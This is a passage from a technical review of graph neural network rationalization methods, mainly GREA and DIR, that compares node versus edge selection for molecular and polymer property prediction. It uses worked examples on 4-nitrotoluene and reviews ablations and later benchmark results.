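Xu and colleagues trained ten models independently, averaged each atom's scores across them, and highlighted the top 30% of atoms, with darker shades for higher scores. They also drew the top 50% for comparison. In both of their polymers, imide rings (which contain a nitrogen between two carbonyl groups) scored higher than nearby benzene rings, and this was easier to see in the top-50% drawings. Averaging makes the highlighting less dependent on a single training run, but the result may not match any of the ten models' masks.

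The cutoff is also separate from γ. With γ = 0.4, the ten scores in 4-nitrotoluene should add up to about 4. If the three atoms of the nitro group scored 0.9 each, the other seven would total about 1.3, or about a third of the sum. A drawing of the top 30% would show only the nitro group, even though all ten atoms would contribute to the rationale vector.

### Coherence as a by-product

The 2022 paper notes that a mask can apply to either nodes or edges, and gives one reason for choosing nodes: "to avoid the computational complexity of edge selection". It mentions coherence only later, as an observation about the drawings. None of the three loss terms directly encourages neighbouring atoms to have similar scores. An earlier method, IB-subgraph, had already selected nodes.

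The number of scores can't explain much of the saving, because these molecules have about as many atoms as bonds. The 2024 paper even scores edges itself when it classifies nodes in a network. For each node v and neighbour u, a small network computes a soft score from their original features:

$$m_{vu} = \sigma(\text{MLP}([x_v \,\|\, x_u]))$$

The symbol ‖ joins the two lists of features end to end. The score then weights the message from u to v in every round that builds the rationale vector. The environment uses 1 − m_{vu} as the weight in the first round and ordinary message passing after that. This version selects edges without ranking them or cutting the graph, so DIR's heavy computation comes from those steps rather than from scoring the edges.

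GREA and DIR therefore differ in more than whether they select nodes or edges. GREA's mask is soft, its atom vectors come from the uncut molecule, and it combines vectors, whereas DIR combines class scores. An experiment could isolate the effect of selecting nodes by giving GREA a soft mask on bonds, or by making DIR rank atoms, and leaving everything else unchanged. Liu and colleagues instead added GREA's environment replacement to DIR and removed it from GREA. Those tests measure how replacement affects accuracy, but they don't show why the bonds are scattered.

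The explanation for DIR's weaker predictions also changed between the two papers. In 2022, Liu and colleagues wrote that selecting edges loses the atoms' original context. The 2024 paper puts more weight on re-encoding, in which DIR processes an incomplete subgraph with a half-trained encoder. It adds that DIR's way of changing environments was designed for classification and does not suit numerical properties. It still attributes the scattered bonds to edge selection, as the 2022 paper did.

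### The journal version and the software

The 2024 journal paper renames the method RGDA and extends it to node classification, which raises the number of datasets from 11 to 17. For whole molecules and polymers, the method and its scores are unchanged. The paper also adds ordinary graph neural networks to the comparison and corrects the 2022 text, which had swapped the losses for the separator and the predictor.

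The first author's software package, torch_molecule, includes GREA with a default γ of 0.4, five layers and a virtual node. For each molecule, GREA returns a prediction, a variance and a list of atom scores called "node_importance", with no cutoff applied. The package also includes DIR, which keeps 80% of the bonds by default. According to torch_molecule's *Molecular Property Prediction Models* documentation, DIR's standard prediction function returns only the predicted property, so comparing the two models' rationales would require extracting the bond scores separately.

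The original code still comes with the oxygen-permeability data used for the 2022 drawings. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues withdrew the other three polymer datasets at the request of the Japanese materials database that had supplied them.

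## Why do selected edges scatter, and do selected nodes stay together?

Liu and colleagues attributed the pattern in their polymer drawings to the fact that DIR selects edges and to the context in GREA's atom vectors. 4-Nitrotoluene is small enough that we can test both explanations by hand, and the result supports selecting nodes less strongly than the drawings suggest.

### Ranking the bonds

Suppose a network gives each atom a vector of two numbers. The values in this example are invented, and real vectors are much longer (DIR's network for the HIV molecules uses 300 numbers).

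| Atom | Vector |
|---|---|
| Oa, Ob | (2, 0) |
| N | (1, 0.5) |
| C1 | (0.2, 0.5) |
| C2, C6 | (0, 1.5) |
| C3, C5 | (0, 1.4) |
| C4 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| C7 | (−0.5, 0.2) |

DIR's rule, the sigmoid of a dot product, then gives each bond a score:

| Bond | Dot product | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C2–C3, C5–C6 | 2.10 | 0.89 |
| N–Oa, N–Ob | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| C1–C2, C1–C6 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| C3–C4, C4–C5 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
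| N–C1 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| C4–C7 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* gives 40% as an example of the ratio r. At r = 0.4, the rationale has four bonds: C2–C3, C5–C6 and both N–O bonds. It includes the whole nitro group but also two opposite sides of the ring, so it is in three pieces.

At r = 0.8, the value used for the HIV molecules, the eight selected bonds include all of the ring and the nitro group but not the N–C1 bond that joins them. The rationale therefore contains nine of the ten atoms but is in two pieces. As the number of selected bonds increases from one to ten, the number of pieces is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1.

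The immediate cause is that DIR ranks the bonds one by one. N–C1 scores 0.61 whether or not the bonds on either side of it are in the rationale, so its score does not reflect whether it would connect them. Some edge-scoring methods do take adjacent edges into account. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes one such method, PGExplainer, which trains a small network to score graph edges for an already trained model and has an optional loss term that ties the scores of adjacent edges together.

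The dot product also depends on the length of the vectors. C1 and C4 have short vectors here, which lowers the scores of all their bonds. Both atoms are branching points with three bonds each, so the bonds that would keep the rationale connected rank lower.

Whether a rationale stays in one piece also depends on the shape of the molecule. If it leaves out one bond of a ring, the ring's atoms are still connected through the other bonds, but leaving out a bond outside a ring cuts the molecule in two. 4-Nitrotoluene has four bonds outside its ring. Three of them lead to a single atom (Oa, Ob or C7), which drops out of the rationale along with its bond. Only the loss of N–C1 leaves bonds on both sides, so just one of the ten possible rationales with nine bonds is in two pieces.

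Larger molecules have more bonds of this kind. The polymers in the oxygen-permeability data have between four and five independent rings each, judging by their average numbers of atoms and bonds. Unless the rings are fused, leaving out any bond on a path between two of them can split the rationale.

### Scoring the atoms

The simplest version of GREA's scoring network computes σ(w·z + b), where z is the atom's vector and w and b are learned in training. The table shows the results for three choices of w and b, using the same vectors as before. Atoms that score above 0.5 are in the rationale.

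| Atom | w = (2, 0), b = −1 | w = (0, 2), b = −2 | w = (2, 2), b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oa, Ob | **0.95** | 0.12 | **0.88** |
| N | **0.73** | 0.27 | **0.73** |
| C1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| C2, C6 | 0.27 | **0.73** | **0.73** |
| C3, C5 | 0.27 | **0.69** | **0.69** |
| C4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| C7 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Pieces | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With w = (2, 0), the rationale is the entire nitro group and nothing else. With w = (0, 2), it consists of C2, C3, C5 and C6, which form two separate pairs because C1 and C4 are missing. With w = (2, 2), it is exactly the subgraph that DIR selected at r = 0.4.

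Selecting nodes therefore does not guarantee a coherent explanation. All three choices use the same atom vectors and differ only in which direction of the latent space the scoring network has learned to score highly. Training sets that direction to reduce the prediction error, so it produces a connected selection only if that selection also predicts well.

### Is it easier for atoms to be adjacent?

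Perhaps bonds scatter more than atoms simply because there are more ways for them to be apart. A ring is the easiest case to check. A ring of n atoms also has n bonds. Select k of the bonds at random, with k smaller than n, and go round clockwise. Each piece ends at a selected bond whose next bond is not selected, so the number of pieces equals the number of such places. A given bond is selected with probability k/n, and the next one is then unselected with probability (n − k)/(n − 1). Adding this up over n bonds gives the average number of pieces:

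$$n \cdot \frac{k}{n} \cdot \frac{n-k}{n-1} = \frac{k(n-k)}{n-1}$$

The same argument applies to atoms and gives the same formula. Three bonds or three atoms on a benzene ring form 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 pieces on average.

Branching tips the balance slightly towards bonds. 4-Nitrotoluene has 45 possible pairs of bonds, and 13 of them share an atom. It also has 45 pairs of atoms, of which only 10 share a bond. The reason is that N, C1 and C4 each have three bonds, and three bonds at one atom all touch one another, whereas the three atoms at their far ends do not. The gap widens a little as the selection grows:

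| Number selected at random | Average pieces: bonds | Average pieces: atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.37 | 2.67 |

Selecting six or seven atoms instead of four, to match the average of about 6.4 atoms that four bonds cover, doesn't reverse the result. Six random atoms form 2.67 pieces on average, and seven form 2.37.

Counting therefore does not explain why DIR's rationales would be more scattered than GREA's. In the worked example, DIR's ranking spread its four bonds across three pieces, more than four randomly chosen bonds would form on average.

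The definition of the subgraph does favor node selection in one respect, because it includes every bond between the selected atoms. On the benzene ring, three random bonds form 1.8 pieces on average, but adding the missing bonds between the same atoms always gives a single piece. Adding missing bonds would also repair DIR's rationale at r = 0.8, because it already contains both N and C1 and would regain the bond between them. At r = 0.4 it would change nothing, since no two of the three pieces are adjacent. This advantage has little to do with latent space, because anyone could apply the same step to DIR's output before drawing it.

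### Symmetric atoms

The two highest-scoring bonds in the example, C2–C3 and C5–C6, are on opposite sides of the ring and have exactly the same score. The numbers are invented, but the tie follows from the molecule's symmetry. Swapping C2 with C6 and C3 with C5 leaves the molecular graph unchanged, and a graph neural network computes identical representations for atoms that such a swap exchanges. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025), a paper about models that build graphs step by step, proves that this holds for both nodes and edges under any function whose output doesn't depend on the order in which the atoms are listed.

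With the vectors above, the ten bonds have only six different scores. If the cutoff falls between two tied bonds, the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the bonds in the file. At K = 3, for example, DIR would take one N–O bond and leave the other, and the nitro group would be broken either way. (Chemical software usually writes a nitro group with one double-bonded oxygen and one negatively charged oxygen. Their starting features then differ, and this particular tie disappears. The ties in the ring remain.)

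DIR's atom features include shortest-path distances, but these can't separate symmetric atoms because a symmetry preserves distances. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* gave the nodes of its Spurious-Motif graphs random features, which can separate symmetric nodes. Exact ties can therefore occur in molecules but would not have shown up in those tests.

Scoring a bond from its two atoms can also give the same score to bonds that are not equivalent by symmetry. Prismane, an isomer of benzene, has its six carbons at the corners of a triangular prism. All six are equivalent, so they have the same vector, and the dot product gives all nine bonds the same score, even though six are sides of triangles and three connect the triangles. *Improving Graph Neural Networks on Multi-node Tasks with the Labeling Trick* (2023) traces this kind of failure to computing the two node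 vectors independently. Its remedy is to mark the two nodes of the pair being scored with a 1 and all others with a 0, then run the network again. For rationales, this would mean one run per bond, or about 41 for an average polymer in the oxygen data.

Even without exact symmetry, two atoms have the same vector after three rounds of message passing if their surroundings match out to three bonds, however far apart they are. A virtual node doesn't change this, since it sends every atom the same message. If a long molecule has an ester group at each end, a ranking that puts one near the top will tend to put the other there too.

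Symmetric atoms tie just as symmetric bonds do, and in 4-nitrotoluene the atom ties are worse for connectedness. The tied atom pairs are Oa and Ob, C2 and C6, and C3 and C5, and none of these pairs is bonded, whereas three of the four tied bond pairs share an atom. Symmetry explains why a rationale can appear in several places at once, but it is not a reason to prefer nodes. The repetition is sometimes correct, as with the two nitro groups of p-dinitrobenzene.

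### Do neighbouring atoms have similar vectors?

The remaining suggestion is that atom vectors containing context lead to coherent rationales. The best argument for it is that message passing makes the vectors of neighbouring nodes more similar. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) showed this for the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the two network types that Liu and colleagues used. Apart from its learned weights, each GCN layer replaces a node's vector with a weighted average of that vector and its neighbours' vectors, an operation known as Laplacian smoothing.

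A single number per atom is enough to show the effect. Suppose each oxygen in 4-nitrotoluene starts at 1 and every other atom starts at 0. Each step then replaces every atom's number with the unweighted average over that atom and its neighbours.

| Atom | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oa, Ob | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.133 |
| N | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.133 |
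| C1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.133 |

Before the first round, a threshold would select two isolated oxygens. After one round, the nitrogen has the same value as the oxygens, and a threshold of 0.3 selects the whole nitro group, as it does after two rounds. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation and shows why some smoothing is useful. On the Cora citation network, Li and colleagues found that two-layer networks reached 80% accuracy with the averaging step and 56% without it.

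Too much smoothing destroys the effect, because all atoms end up with the same number. A GCN weights the average differently, and Li and colleagues prove that, without learned weights, its values in the limit are proportional to the square root of the node's degree, the number of its neighbours (counting the node itself). *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers worry too much about over-smoothing, likewise predicts that over-smoothed GCN vectors scale with degree. A scoring network could then tell atoms apart only by how many bonds they have. In 4-nitrotoluene, the top three would be the branching atoms N, C1 and C4, which form two separate pieces. If the scoring network favoured low values instead, the top three would be Oa, Ob and C7, and no two of them are bonded.

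Researchers disagree about how much real networks smooth their vectors. *Node Similarity Preserving Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) agrees that a GCN layer tends to make connected nodes more similar. *Measuring and Relieving the Over-smoothing Problem for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) introduced mean average distance (MAD), the average cosine distance between the vectors of different nodes, and found that vectors become more alike as layers are added. *GraphCliff* (2025) applied MAD to molecules in a study of how small structural changes can alter a compound's activity. MAD fell clearly with depth in most of its baseline networks. In graph attention networks it fell as low as 10⁻⁵, which the paper takes to mean that neighbouring atoms had become highly similar.

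For rationales to hold together, bonded atoms should be more alike than distant ones. A low MAD doesn't quite show this, because MAD also falls when all pairs of atoms become alike, which leaves the scoring network less information for telling atoms apart.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, dispute that smoothing is a general property of graph neural networks at all. They measured the squared differences between the vectors of linked nodes, added up over all edges:

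$$DE = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{(u,v)} \lVert h_u - h_v \rVert^2, \qquad RQ = \frac{DE}{\sum_v \lVert h_v \rVert^2}$$

DE has a factor of one half because its sum counts each edge in both directions. DE can fall merely because all the vectors shrink, so RQ divides by their overall size. On Cora, with 50 random seeds, DE collapsed in the GCN as layers were added but RQ stayed nearly flat, so the GCN's vectors were shrinking without becoming relatively more alike. In GIN, which sums over neighbours instead of averaging, DE exploded. RQ did fall in graph attention networks and in GraphSAGE, another common type. Doubling the weights reversed the trend in DE for several networks.

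Liu and colleagues' experiments use two network types, GCN and GIN, but the evidence for relative smoothing is strongest for other types. The Cora results may not carry over exactly to molecules, because Cora is a citation network, but they make it hard to assume that GREA's atom vectors are smooth.

Training can also work against smoothing. *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies* (2022) proves, for a simple class of graph convolutions, that the learned weight matrix can make the vectors of neighbouring nodes either more similar or less similar. If a property depends on the contrast between the nitrogen and the carbon next to it, a network might well learn to increase that contrast.

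Even where vectors are smooth, the rationale can scatter. The invented vectors are an example. The average squared distance between bonded atoms is 0.81, against 2.78 for atoms that aren't bonded, so neighbours are much more alike than other pairs. DIR's rule still gave three pieces, and two of the three atom scorings gave more than one. For the simple scoring network, the difference between two atoms' scores has an upper limit:

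$$|m_u - m_v| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert z_u - z_v \rVert$$

With w = (0, 2), this limit keeps C2 and C3 within 0.05 of each other. But it lets C1 and C2 differ by as much as 0.51, which is enough for a threshold to fall between them, and it loosens as training makes w longer.

DIR also computes its bond scores from message-passing vectors. If smoothing gives neighbouring atoms similar scores, it should do the same for neighbouring bonds, which share an atom and have similar atoms at their other ends. Smoothing could explain the contrast between the two models only if it made neighbouring atoms' scores more alike than neighbouring bonds' scores, and the polymer drawings don't test that.

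### Connected rationales from scored edges

Drawings from a different group of methods suggest that edge selection isn't the decisive factor. In *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced TAGE, a method for explaining trained networks, and compared it with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They tested the methods on several datasets, including BACE, which has 1,513 molecules labelled by whether they inhibit the human enzyme β-secretase 1. All three methods score bonds, and the drawings highlight the top 10%, or three or four of the 37 bonds in an average molecule.

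GNNExplainer and PGExplainer highlighted scattered bonds, while TAGE tended to highlight bonds that formed a connected substructure. Some of these substructures made chemical sense. In one molecule, TAGE highlighted a 2-imidazoline ring, which is common to a published series of similar inhibitors. In two others, it highlighted a chain, –C(=O)–C–N(H)–C(OH)–, shared by a second series of inhibitors. The other methods highlighted groups such as =O and –OCF₃, which inhibitors do not necessarily contain, as Xie and colleagues note.

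The comparison between TAGE and PGExplainer is especially informative because both explained the same frozen network, a five-layer GIN. They therefore worked from the same atom vectors, including any smoothing in them. Both also score a bond by feeding the vectors of its two atoms to a small neural network. (TAGE's network has an extra input that indicates which parts of the molecule's vector matter for the task.) TAGE's loss has no term for connectedness, only penalties on the size of the scores and on scores near the middle of the range.

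PGExplainer is trained to find a subgraph that preserves the network's prediction, while TAGE is trained to find one that preserves the network's vector for the whole molecule, or selected parts of that vector. Xie and colleagues argue that TAGE's requirement is stricter, since molecules with quite different vectors can lead to similar predictions. It may also favour connected bonds. When the network processes the subgraph, message passing can't cross a gap, so an isolated bond yields vectors that depend on only two atoms. A connected fragment can come closer to the vectors its atoms had in the full molecule. This explanation is a conjecture that Xie and colleagues don't test.

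The two methods also differed in training data, with TAGE trained on two million unlabelled molecules and PGExplainer on BACE alone. Xie and colleagues also trained a version of TAGE on BACE alone and measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the highlighted part. The average fall was 0.40 for this version, 0.38 for the original and 0.25 for PGExplainer, with standard deviations of around 0.3. The extra data doesn't seem to account for TAGE's higher score. We don't know whether it accounts for the connected pictures, because the drawings show only the version trained on the larger set. The drawings also cover just a few molecules, and Xie and colleagues did not count the separate pieces in each explanation.

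## Which approach did better on polymers and molecules?

GREA predicted better than DIR in every test that Liu and colleagues reported in 2022, often by a wide margin. Their evidence that its rationales are also more coherent is much weaker and consists of drawings of three polymers. Better predictions don't show that the rationales are more coherent, because a model can predict well from scattered atoms or badly from a single connected group.

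### GREA's results

The four polymer datasets cover glass transition temperature (7,174 polymers), melting temperature (3,651), density (1,694) and oxygen permeability (595). Each graph shows one repeating unit of a polymer, with two extra nodes that mark where the unit joins its neighbours. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the polymers to training, 10% to validation and 30% to testing, which leaves only about 357 training examples for oxygen permeability.

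The seven molecule datasets come from the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) and all have yes-or-no labels. They range in size from 1,427 drugs labelled by their side effects to the 41,127 HIV molecules. OGB's scaffold split puts molecules with different core structures into different subsets, so the test molecules have cores that are absent from the training set. This is a harder test than a random split, where the training set may contain polymers very similar to those in the test set.

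Liu and colleagues ran each method ten times with each of two encoders, GCN and GIN. They scored the polymer predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For molecules they used AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

GREA had the best average score in all 22 combinations of dataset and encoder, though its lead over the strongest alternative was often small. On melting temperature with GCN, GREA scored 0.716 and OOD-GNN scored 0.714, with standard deviations of around 0.02. (OOD-GNN trains a network to weaken the statistical links between relevant and irrelevant information in its vectors.) DIR did much worse, scoring 0.380 on the same task. On oxygen permeability with the same encoder, DIR's root mean square error was 2,028 Barrer, the unit of gas permeability, compared with 524 for GREA.

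### The three polymers

The drawings show three polymers from the oxygen-permeability test set. In the first, GREA highlighted non-aromatic rings and methyl groups. Liu and colleagues considered this chemically sensible. Non-aromatic rings leave more free volume for gas to pass through, and methyl groups keep the polymer chains from packing closely, so both should raise permeability.

DIR highlighted double-bonded oxygens, ethers and nitrogen atoms in all three polymers, and it overestimated the permeability each time. Earlier polymer research associates these groups with lower permeability. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that DIR had treated the groups as increasing permeability. In the second and third polymers, GREA highlighted fused heterocyclic rings, which share a side and each contain at least one atom other than carbon. Liu and colleagues took this repetition as a sign that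 GREA finds patterns that hold across polymers.

This chemical interpretation is weaker than it looks, because a mask shows which atoms count towards the prediction but not whether they raise or lower it. A group that reduces permeability belongs in a good rationale just as much as one that increases it. For the second and third polymers, GREA is credited with suppressing non-aromatic rings and methyl groups, even though these same groups made its rationale a good one for the first polymer. A chemist could therefore find a sensible interpretation for many different masks.

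The claim about coherence doesn't depend on the chemistry, but it is based on the same three drawings, which Liu and colleagues judged by eye. They did not count the pieces in each rationale, ask chemists to rate the drawings without telling them which model had produced each one, or compare the rationales with known ones. They also don't explain how they chose these three polymers from the roughly 179 in the test set.

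The two models also differed greatly in how well they predicted. The drawings come from the GIN versions, whose average R² on this dataset was 0.501 for DIR and 0.930 for GREA. DIR's score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.309). A poorly trained model could make a scattered selection whether it scored bonds or atoms.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of DIR with GREA's environment replacement. It still selects edges, but its R² on oxygen permeability was 0.743 with GIN and 0.915 with GCN. Drawings of its rationales could have helped to separate these explanations, but they reported only its accuracy. If the bonds it selected were scattered too, poor training would be a less likely cause of the scattering.

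### What environment replacement explains

This version of DIR belongs to an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component to measure its effect. The other half of the experiment removed replacement from GREA, which then trained on its rationales alone. The results for oxygen permeability with GCN are as follows:

| R² on oxygen permeability | Without replacement | With replacement |
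|---|---|---|
| Selects edges (DIR) | 0.135 ± 0.068 | 0.915 ± 0.031 |
| Selects nodes (GREA) | 0.459 ± 0.254 | 0.941 ± 0.018 |

"Without replacement" means something slightly different in each row. DIR always pairs rationales with other environments by combining class scores, so the top row shows the effect of adding GREA's method to DIR's.

Replacement raised DIR's score by 0.780 and GREA's by 0.482. With it, the two models differed by only 0.026, less than the standard deviation of DIR's runs. So on the dataset the drawings came from, replacement accounts for nearly all of GREA's advantage in prediction with this encoder. GREA's scores also varied much less between runs with replacement.

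The results differ on other datasets. The table has separate rows for two of the seven molecule datasets, HIV and Tox21, and its last row averages all seven. Tox21 labels molecules by several measures of toxicity.

| Dataset (GCN) | DIR | DIR with replacement | GREA without replacement | GREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting temperature, R² | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.679 | 0.716 |
| Tox21, AUC | 0.473 | 0.744 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
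| HIV, AUC | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| Seven molecule datasets, mean AUC | 0.615 | 0.720 | 0.730 | 0.753 |

On melting temperature, replacement helped DIR, but DIR still trailed GREA by 0.196. On Tox21, replacement made almost no difference to GREA, which was well ahead of DIR even without it. On HIV, replacement did little for DIR, and GREA without replacement was slightly worse than DIR, so GREA's lead there depended on combining replacement with the rest of its design.

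On average over the seven molecule datasets, adding replacement to DIR closed about three-quarters of the gap to GREA. Switching to GREA's design without replacement closed slightly more. These shares add up to more than the whole gap, so their gains partly overlap. Replacement raised the average score of both models in all 22 combinations of dataset and encoder, and GREA still beat DIR in all 22 when both used replacement.

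GREA's remaining advantage can't be attributed to node selection, because GREA also encodes the whole molecule and the ablation never varied these two features separately.

### Was DIR a fair baseline?

DIR's AUC on Tox21 was 0.473, which is below chance, and 0.508 with GIN. A model that ranks toxic molecules no better than chance has failed to train. Edge selection alone can't be the reason, since DIR with replacement also selects edges and reached 0.744. Part of the apparent benefit of replacement may therefore come from fixing this training failure.

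Tuning is one possible cause. Liu and colleagues list the settings they tried for GREA, including 16 target sizes for the rationale, three learning rates and four batch sizes. They ran DIR from its official code but report no range of settings for it. In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, the weight λ on DIR's variance term differed widely between datasets, so a value taken from one of them could easily fail on a new dataset.

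Liu and colleagues' scores for DIR can be checked directly on the HIV molecules, because DIR's original experiments included them. Liu and colleagues obtained an AUC of 74.7% with GCN and 75.3% with GIN. DIR scored 77.05% in the original experiments and 76.34% when another group later reran it after wide tuning. GREA with GIN scored 79.3%, higher than all of these, but its lead shrinks from 4.0 points over Liu and colleagues' GIN result to 2.3 over DIR's original figure.

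A deeper problem with the polymer comparison is that DIR was designed for classification. During training, it makes a joint prediction by multiplying the rationale's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that comes from the environment. This can change the balance between several classes, but it can only shrink the output when that output is a single number. Suppose a polymer has a permeability of 100 Barrer and the factor is 0.8. The joint prediction is correct when the rationale's output is 125, since 125 × 0.8 = 100. After training, DIR uses the rationale's output alone, so it would predict 125 Barrer.

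If the polymer version kept this rule, DIR would tend to overestimate permeability whichever groups it highlighted, and it did overestimate permeability in all three drawings. Liu and colleagues don't describe how they adapted DIR to numerical properties, so this is a conjecture. The problem is milder for yes-or-no labels. DIR's original network for the HIV molecules had a single output, and multiplying that output by a positive factor can weaken a prediction but can't change the predicted class.

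The variance term may also have hurt DIR's results. An error of 2,028 Barrer is about 4.1 million when squared, and the variance of such losses can be enormous. With a λ chosen for classification, where losses are usually near 1, this term would overwhelm the rest of the objective unless the code rescaled the property first. Liu and colleagues mention rescaling only density, by taking its logarithm. Density is also the polymer property on which DIR came closest to GREA, scoring 0.656 against GREA's 0.717 with GCN. This fits the explanation, but a single dataset is weak support.

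### Later comparisons

DIR's record improves in later papers that include both models, at least in classification. *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023) compared them on 18 datasets in which the test molecules differ systematically from the training molecules. Twelve come from the GOOD benchmark and six from DrugOOD, a similar benchmark for predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets. GREA beat DIR on 13 of the 18.

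Four of those wins were in predicting solubility values, where DIR's errors were about twice those of ordinary training. This is further evidence that DIR is poorly suited to regression. Of the 14 classification datasets, GREA won on nine and DIR on five. DIR's largest win, 74.4 to GREA's 61.0, was on a version of the HIV data in which the relation between a molecule's size and its label changes between training and testing.

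Ordinary training without rationales beat GREA on 11 of the 18 datasets and DIR on 15. Neither way of selecting a rationale reliably improved prediction on unfamiliar molecules, although improving it was one of the main reasons for building rationales into the model.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity*, introduced GRBE, which selects edges as DIR does. It samples each bond with a probability equal to its score, instead of keeping a fixed share of the highest-scoring bonds. It then builds actual new graphs by sampling bonds from the environments of two molecules, combining them into a new environment, and attaching this to the rationale with extra edges. Node degree determines where the extra edges go, so the result may not be a possible molecule.

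GRBE was designed to provide more variety than GREA's replacement, which only reuses existing environments. When Wang and colleagues clustered the environment vectors for the BACE molecules, they found six groups for GREA and 25 for GRBE. The extra variety did not help on this dataset, where GRBE's AUC was 76.2, compared with 76.5 for GREA, 79.3 for DIR and 80.5 for a plain GIN.

GRBE did much better on the synthetic Spurious-Motif graphs. With the strongest bias (b = 0.9), its accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 46.6% for GREA and 37.6% for DIR. A model that selects edges can therefore predict better than GREA, but GRBE differs in too many other ways for this comparison to test whether selecting edges is better than selecting nodes.

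On MUTAG, the mutagenicity dataset, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 87.5% for DIR and 93.9% for GREA. They also give the same figure, 87.53 ± 4.82, as DIR's score for recovering known rationales. Because these are two different measures, the match suggests a copying error, and DIR's accuracy may be wrong.

*Fine-Grained Graph Rationalization* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIG, which selects nodes and, like GREA, encodes the uncut molecule. FIG keeps the K highest-scoring atoms as the rationale. An attention layer then lets every rationale atom exchange information with every environment atom, from the same molecule or another. Training adjusts this layer to increase the prediction error and the rest of the model to reduce it. The rationale must therefore remain predictive while the environment interferes with its individual atoms, whereas GREA only adds one environment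 vector to the rationale's vector.

FIG-VN, a version that needs less computation, averages the atoms into a few virtual nodes and treats some of these as the rationale. The averaging weights depend on each atom's position in the input list, and every virtual node can mix atoms from the whole molecule. The rationale is therefore not a subgraph that can be called coherent or scattered in the usual sense.

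The next table gives the AUC (%) of DIR and GREA from the three papers. For the 2022 experiments, it shows each model's result with whichever encoder worked better. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier.

| Dataset | Liu and colleagues: DIR | GREA | Wang and colleagues: DIR | GREA | Xu and colleagues (FIG): DIR | GREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 75.3 | 79.3 | – | – | 77.1 | 79.3 |
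| Tox21 | 50.8 | 78.2 | – | – | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| BACE | 67.5 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
| BBBP | 65.6 | 69.9 | 65.1 | 68.7 | 70.5 | 69.9 |

DIR's results vary far more between papers than GREA's do. Without environment replacement, DIR's Tox21 score rose from 50.8 to 73.1, which confirms that something went wrong in the 2022 runs. The corrected score is close to the 74.4 that DIR reached with replacement, so on Tox21, at least, replacement may have added little beyond making DIR train properly.

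GREA's apparent consistency is partly an artefact of reused results. In the FIG comparison, Xu and colleagues used published results where they existed, and their four GREA figures match the best ones from 2022. The GRBE comparison gives different figures for GREA, with DIR ahead by 2.9 points on BACE, though GREA's standard deviation was 4.1. Which method leads on BBBP also depends on the paper. The safest reading is that GREA usually beats a properly trained DIR on molecules by a few points, rather than the 15 to 27 that the 2022 results show on BACE and Tox21.

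FIG scored higher than GREA on all four datasets, with 80.1 on HIV, 78.8 on Tox21, 85.3 on BACE and 73.8 on BBBP. It also used stronger encoders that combine message passing with attention. On BACE, the encoder alone scored 79.6, so FIG added 5.7 points. On ZINC, a regression dataset of molecules, the same encoder had a lower error without FIG (0.070) than with it (0.095).

Neither the GRBE paper nor the FIG paper measures coherence, and coherence would be hard to assess at FIG's best settings. FIG predicted best when the rationale contained around three-quarters of the atoms, or about 26 of the 34 in a typical BACE molecule. That many atoms would often be largely connected even if the model had chosen them badly.

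These comparisons have paid less attention to polymers. *POINT²* (2025), a benchmark of ten polymer properties including oxygen permeability, tests GREA alongside plain GCN and GIN networks and models that use chemical fingerprints, which encode a molecule's substructures as a list of numbers. GREA's typical error for glass transition temperature was 37.3 °C on 1,442 test polymers. DIR is not among the models listed, so the benchmark can't show whether better training would have improved DIR's results on polymers as it did on Tox21.

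## Which approach recovers functional groups that are already known?

When the functional group behind a label is known, researchers can check directly whether a model has highlighted the right atoms, which prediction scores don't show. The main test of this kind on molecules includes DIR but not GREA, so the evidence for selecting nodes comes from other methods that score atoms.

### Scoring an explanation against a known group

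The usual measure is AUC, which is how often an atom (or bond) inside the known group gets a higher importance score than one outside it, with ties counted as half. The AUCs below are on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

In the invented scores for 4-nitrotoluene, DIR's rule gave two ring bonds 0.89, the two N–O bonds 0.88 and the other six bonds less. Each N–O bond therefore scores higher than six of the eight bonds outside the nitro group, and the AUC is 75. The atom scores with w = (2, 2) give an AUC of 95, because the group's three atoms score higher than the carbons in 19 of 21 comparisons and tie in the other two. But applying a threshold of 0.5 to these atom scores gave a rationale in three pieces, because four ring carbons also passed it. AUC doesn't measure coherence because it depends only on the ranking, not on the cutoff.

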